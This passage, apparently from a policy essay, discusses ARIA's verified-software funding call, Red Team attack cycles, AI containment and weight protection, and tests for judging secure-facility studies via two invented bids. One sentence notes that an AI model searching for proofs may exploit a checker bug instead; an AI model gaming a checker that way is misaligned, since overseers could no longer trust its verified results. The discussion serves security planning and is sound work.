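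Dalrymple's first idea for a new demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires, and a verified firewall could protect those connections. The May 2026 call widened the idea to any critical software component whose security a machine-checked proof could establish. ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "Blue Teams" to build the components and one "Red Team" to attack them. It now backs eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

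Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The Red Team can watch the builders' work throughout, so it already knows something about the systems when its week begins. But it may have to attack three to five systems in that week, while a state would spend much longer on one. No organisation can be both a builder and part of the Red Team. ARIA pays the Red Team directly under a separate contract worth £2–3 million, so the builders can't punish it for finding a flaw.

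ARIA judges the results by the realism of the threat model, the precision of the specification, what remains unproved, how well the system withstands attack, and whether anyone is likely to use it. These are good standards for a facility too. The application for a Blue Team grant of up to £3.5 million is five pages long, far shorter than the one for the cancelled award. Short applications make sense when a funder can see working software after eight weeks, but it can't learn that early whether a facility's board will resist pressure.

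The new projects don't need a guarded site. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which makes ARIA's case for the call, tells teams to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". The teams must publish their specifications and proofs, whereas the cancelled host would have kept much of its research private.

Some of the results could still be used at such a site. The call's suggested targets include software that protects model weights while a model is running, and proof checkers that are themselves verified. Verified checkers are becoming urgent because an AI model that searches hard enough for a proof may find a bug in the checker instead. But the call excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks. It estimates that attacks on code alone cause 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave most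 of the problem to other measures, such as vetting, inspections and physical barriers.

The programme has little time left for anything new. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives 31 October 2026 as the latest cut-off for bids and 30 November as the decision date. A team that signed its contract four weeks after that would have eleven months before the projects end, enough for five cycles.

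### Whether better models need a separate site

One objection to ARIA's reasoning is that it cancelled the facility just as the facility was becoming necessary. ARIA wanted strong security because the abilities it planned to fund would be dangerous in the wrong hands. If general models gain those abilities anyway, they will need guarding for the same reason.

The usual reply is that the laboratories that develop these models can host the work. They already hold the weights, so nobody has to make and guard a second copy. They also have the chips and the security teams. Anthropic worked with a specialist company, Theorem, on its verification project, which suggests that outside experts can use a laboratory's model without hosting it.

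This reply is convincing about where to keep the weights, since a new charity would probably take years to match its supplier's security, but less convincing about who should control the rest of the process. Anthropic and Theorem worked on open-source libraries, whose code is public, while a grid operator may not want an AI company to know its weak points. A laboratory that sells AI also has a commercial interest in approving the product.

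The funder can leave the model's weights with the supplier, while the institute keeps the world-models, specifications, checker and signing keys, and decides what to release. The institute then needs strong protection against tampering, but it doesn't need a shielded room for a frontier model. A separate site for the weights would make sense if the supplier refused access on reasonable terms, if customers' data couldn't go to the supplier, or if evaluators needed to study the model where its developer couldn't interfere. A study that recommends building one should say which of these conditions applies.

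### Six tests for a study

A funder can apply these tests in about a week. The pass marks are suggestions, but a high mark on one test can't make up for failing another.

| Test | How to check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Are the requirements traceable to threats? | Trace five requirements back to an asset and an attacker, then five serious harms forward to a requirement | No broken links |
| Are the costs sourced? | Find the source of every item above 5% of the budget | A dated quotation or published price for each, with an expensive case |
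| Can the board refuse? | Suppose it refuses the supplier's request, and list what the supplier, funders and members could do within 30 days | The institute can work for another six months |
| Does the plan survive faster AI progress? | Suppose a model that anyone can download matches the contained one after a year | The study names the spending that would stop and the work that would still be worthwhile |
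| Does the money outlast construction? | Compare the opening date with the end of each funder's commitment | Funded use lasts longer than construction |
| Could the authors have recommended against building? | Read the failure conditions and the outsider's report | Someone independent has attacked the plan, and the authors have answered |

The first test works in both directions. Tracing backwards from a requirement reveals expensive measures that nobody needs, such as soundproofing in a server room, and tracing forwards from a harm reveals threats that the study omits.

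The third test is about practical power, so the articles of association aren't enough. A board may have the legal right to refuse a release and still give in because the supplier can switch off the key server the next morning.

### Two invented bids

The *Fortress* bid asks for £21.6 million to open its own SL5 site by the end of 2027. Two former intelligence officers helped write it, and it traces all 30 of its requirements to named threats. It bases the building cost on an average price for American secure rooms and leaves out most of the extra cost of SL5. The supplier would appoint two of the nine trustees and could end the model licence with 30 days' notice. The main research goal is to solve twice as many grid problems as today's general models. An outside engineer has reviewed the plan, and the authors have answered each criticism.

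The *Tenant* bid is for £12 million over two years to fund 25 staff in rented SL3 rooms on a shared government site. The closed model stays with its supplier, and four employees travel there to use it. The supplier must give a year's notice and has no seat on the board. The team has obtained written quotations for the rooms and computers, and would test each month whether an open model could replace the closed one. But nobody outside the team has reviewed the plan.

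| Test | Fortress | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Pass | Fail: nothing protects customers' grid data at the supplier's premises |
| Costs | Fail: about £7.4m short at the example institute's prices | Pass |
| Board | Fail: work could stop after 30 days | Pass |
| AI progress | Fail: general models may reach the research goal before the site opens | Pass: the team would drop the closed model and keep the checker and world-models |
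| Money | Fail: 18 months of construction for six months of use | Pass: four months of preparation for 20 months of use |
| Independence | Pass | Fail: no outside review |

The difficulty of fixing the failures matters more than their number. Fortress could negotiate a longer notice period in a few weeks, but it can't find £7.4 million or an extra year within a two-year grant. Its funder should reject the building and pay the authors to publish a version of their threat analysis, which is the best part of the bid.

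Tenant can probably fix both of its failures. An outside review would take ten days. The data problem is harder, because disguising the numbers doesn't work very well. If the team changed the units in the battery's world-model, the supplier couldn't tell how large the grid was. But it could still work out how quickly a power shortage would push the frequency out of its band, which is what an attacker wants to know. The team could instead run the model on hardware that hides customers' data from the supplier's staff, or start with customers who accept the risk. The funder should offer a small extension and decide again when it ends.

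### When to commit the money

Fortress also has an unrealistic date. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, but the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so to finish within the programme a new charity would probably have to reach SL5 before the leading laboratories do. If it kept to the task force's schedule instead, it would need one or two more years of funding just to reach SL5. At the example institute's running costs of £7.5 million a year, that adds £7.5–15 million before any extra spending on SL5. A funder that wants an SL5 site would therefore have to commit money well beyond 2027.

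For a smaller site, the choice is often between building now and waiting a year to see how AI develops. Let p be the chance that a year's progress makes the site unnecessary, C the money lost if the funder builds it and doesn't need it, and V the value lost through a year's delay if the site turns out to be needed. Building now is better if

(1 − p) × V > p × C

The example institute's secure rooms cost £3 million, which it couldn't recover. If p is 50%, it should build now only if a year's delay would cost more than £3 million. If p is 80%, the threshold rises to £12 million. Better control of Britain's grid could be worth more than £12 million a year, but much of the work can continue in rented rooms while the funder waits, so a delay would lose only the value of the work that needs the secure site.

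The formula assumes that a year is long enough to find out, so someone should keep checking the study's failure conditions while the funder waits. The funder should also keep paying for anything that would be useful either way, including the world-models, the checker and the building drawings.

A decision to stop should include conditions for reopening it. For the example institute, the funder could reconsider if a supplier offered a licence with a year's notice and the government offered space on a guarded site for at least five years. Those offers would remove two of the main obstacles to an SL4 site. The team could then update its study in a few weeks by rechecking prices, threats and the latest models.
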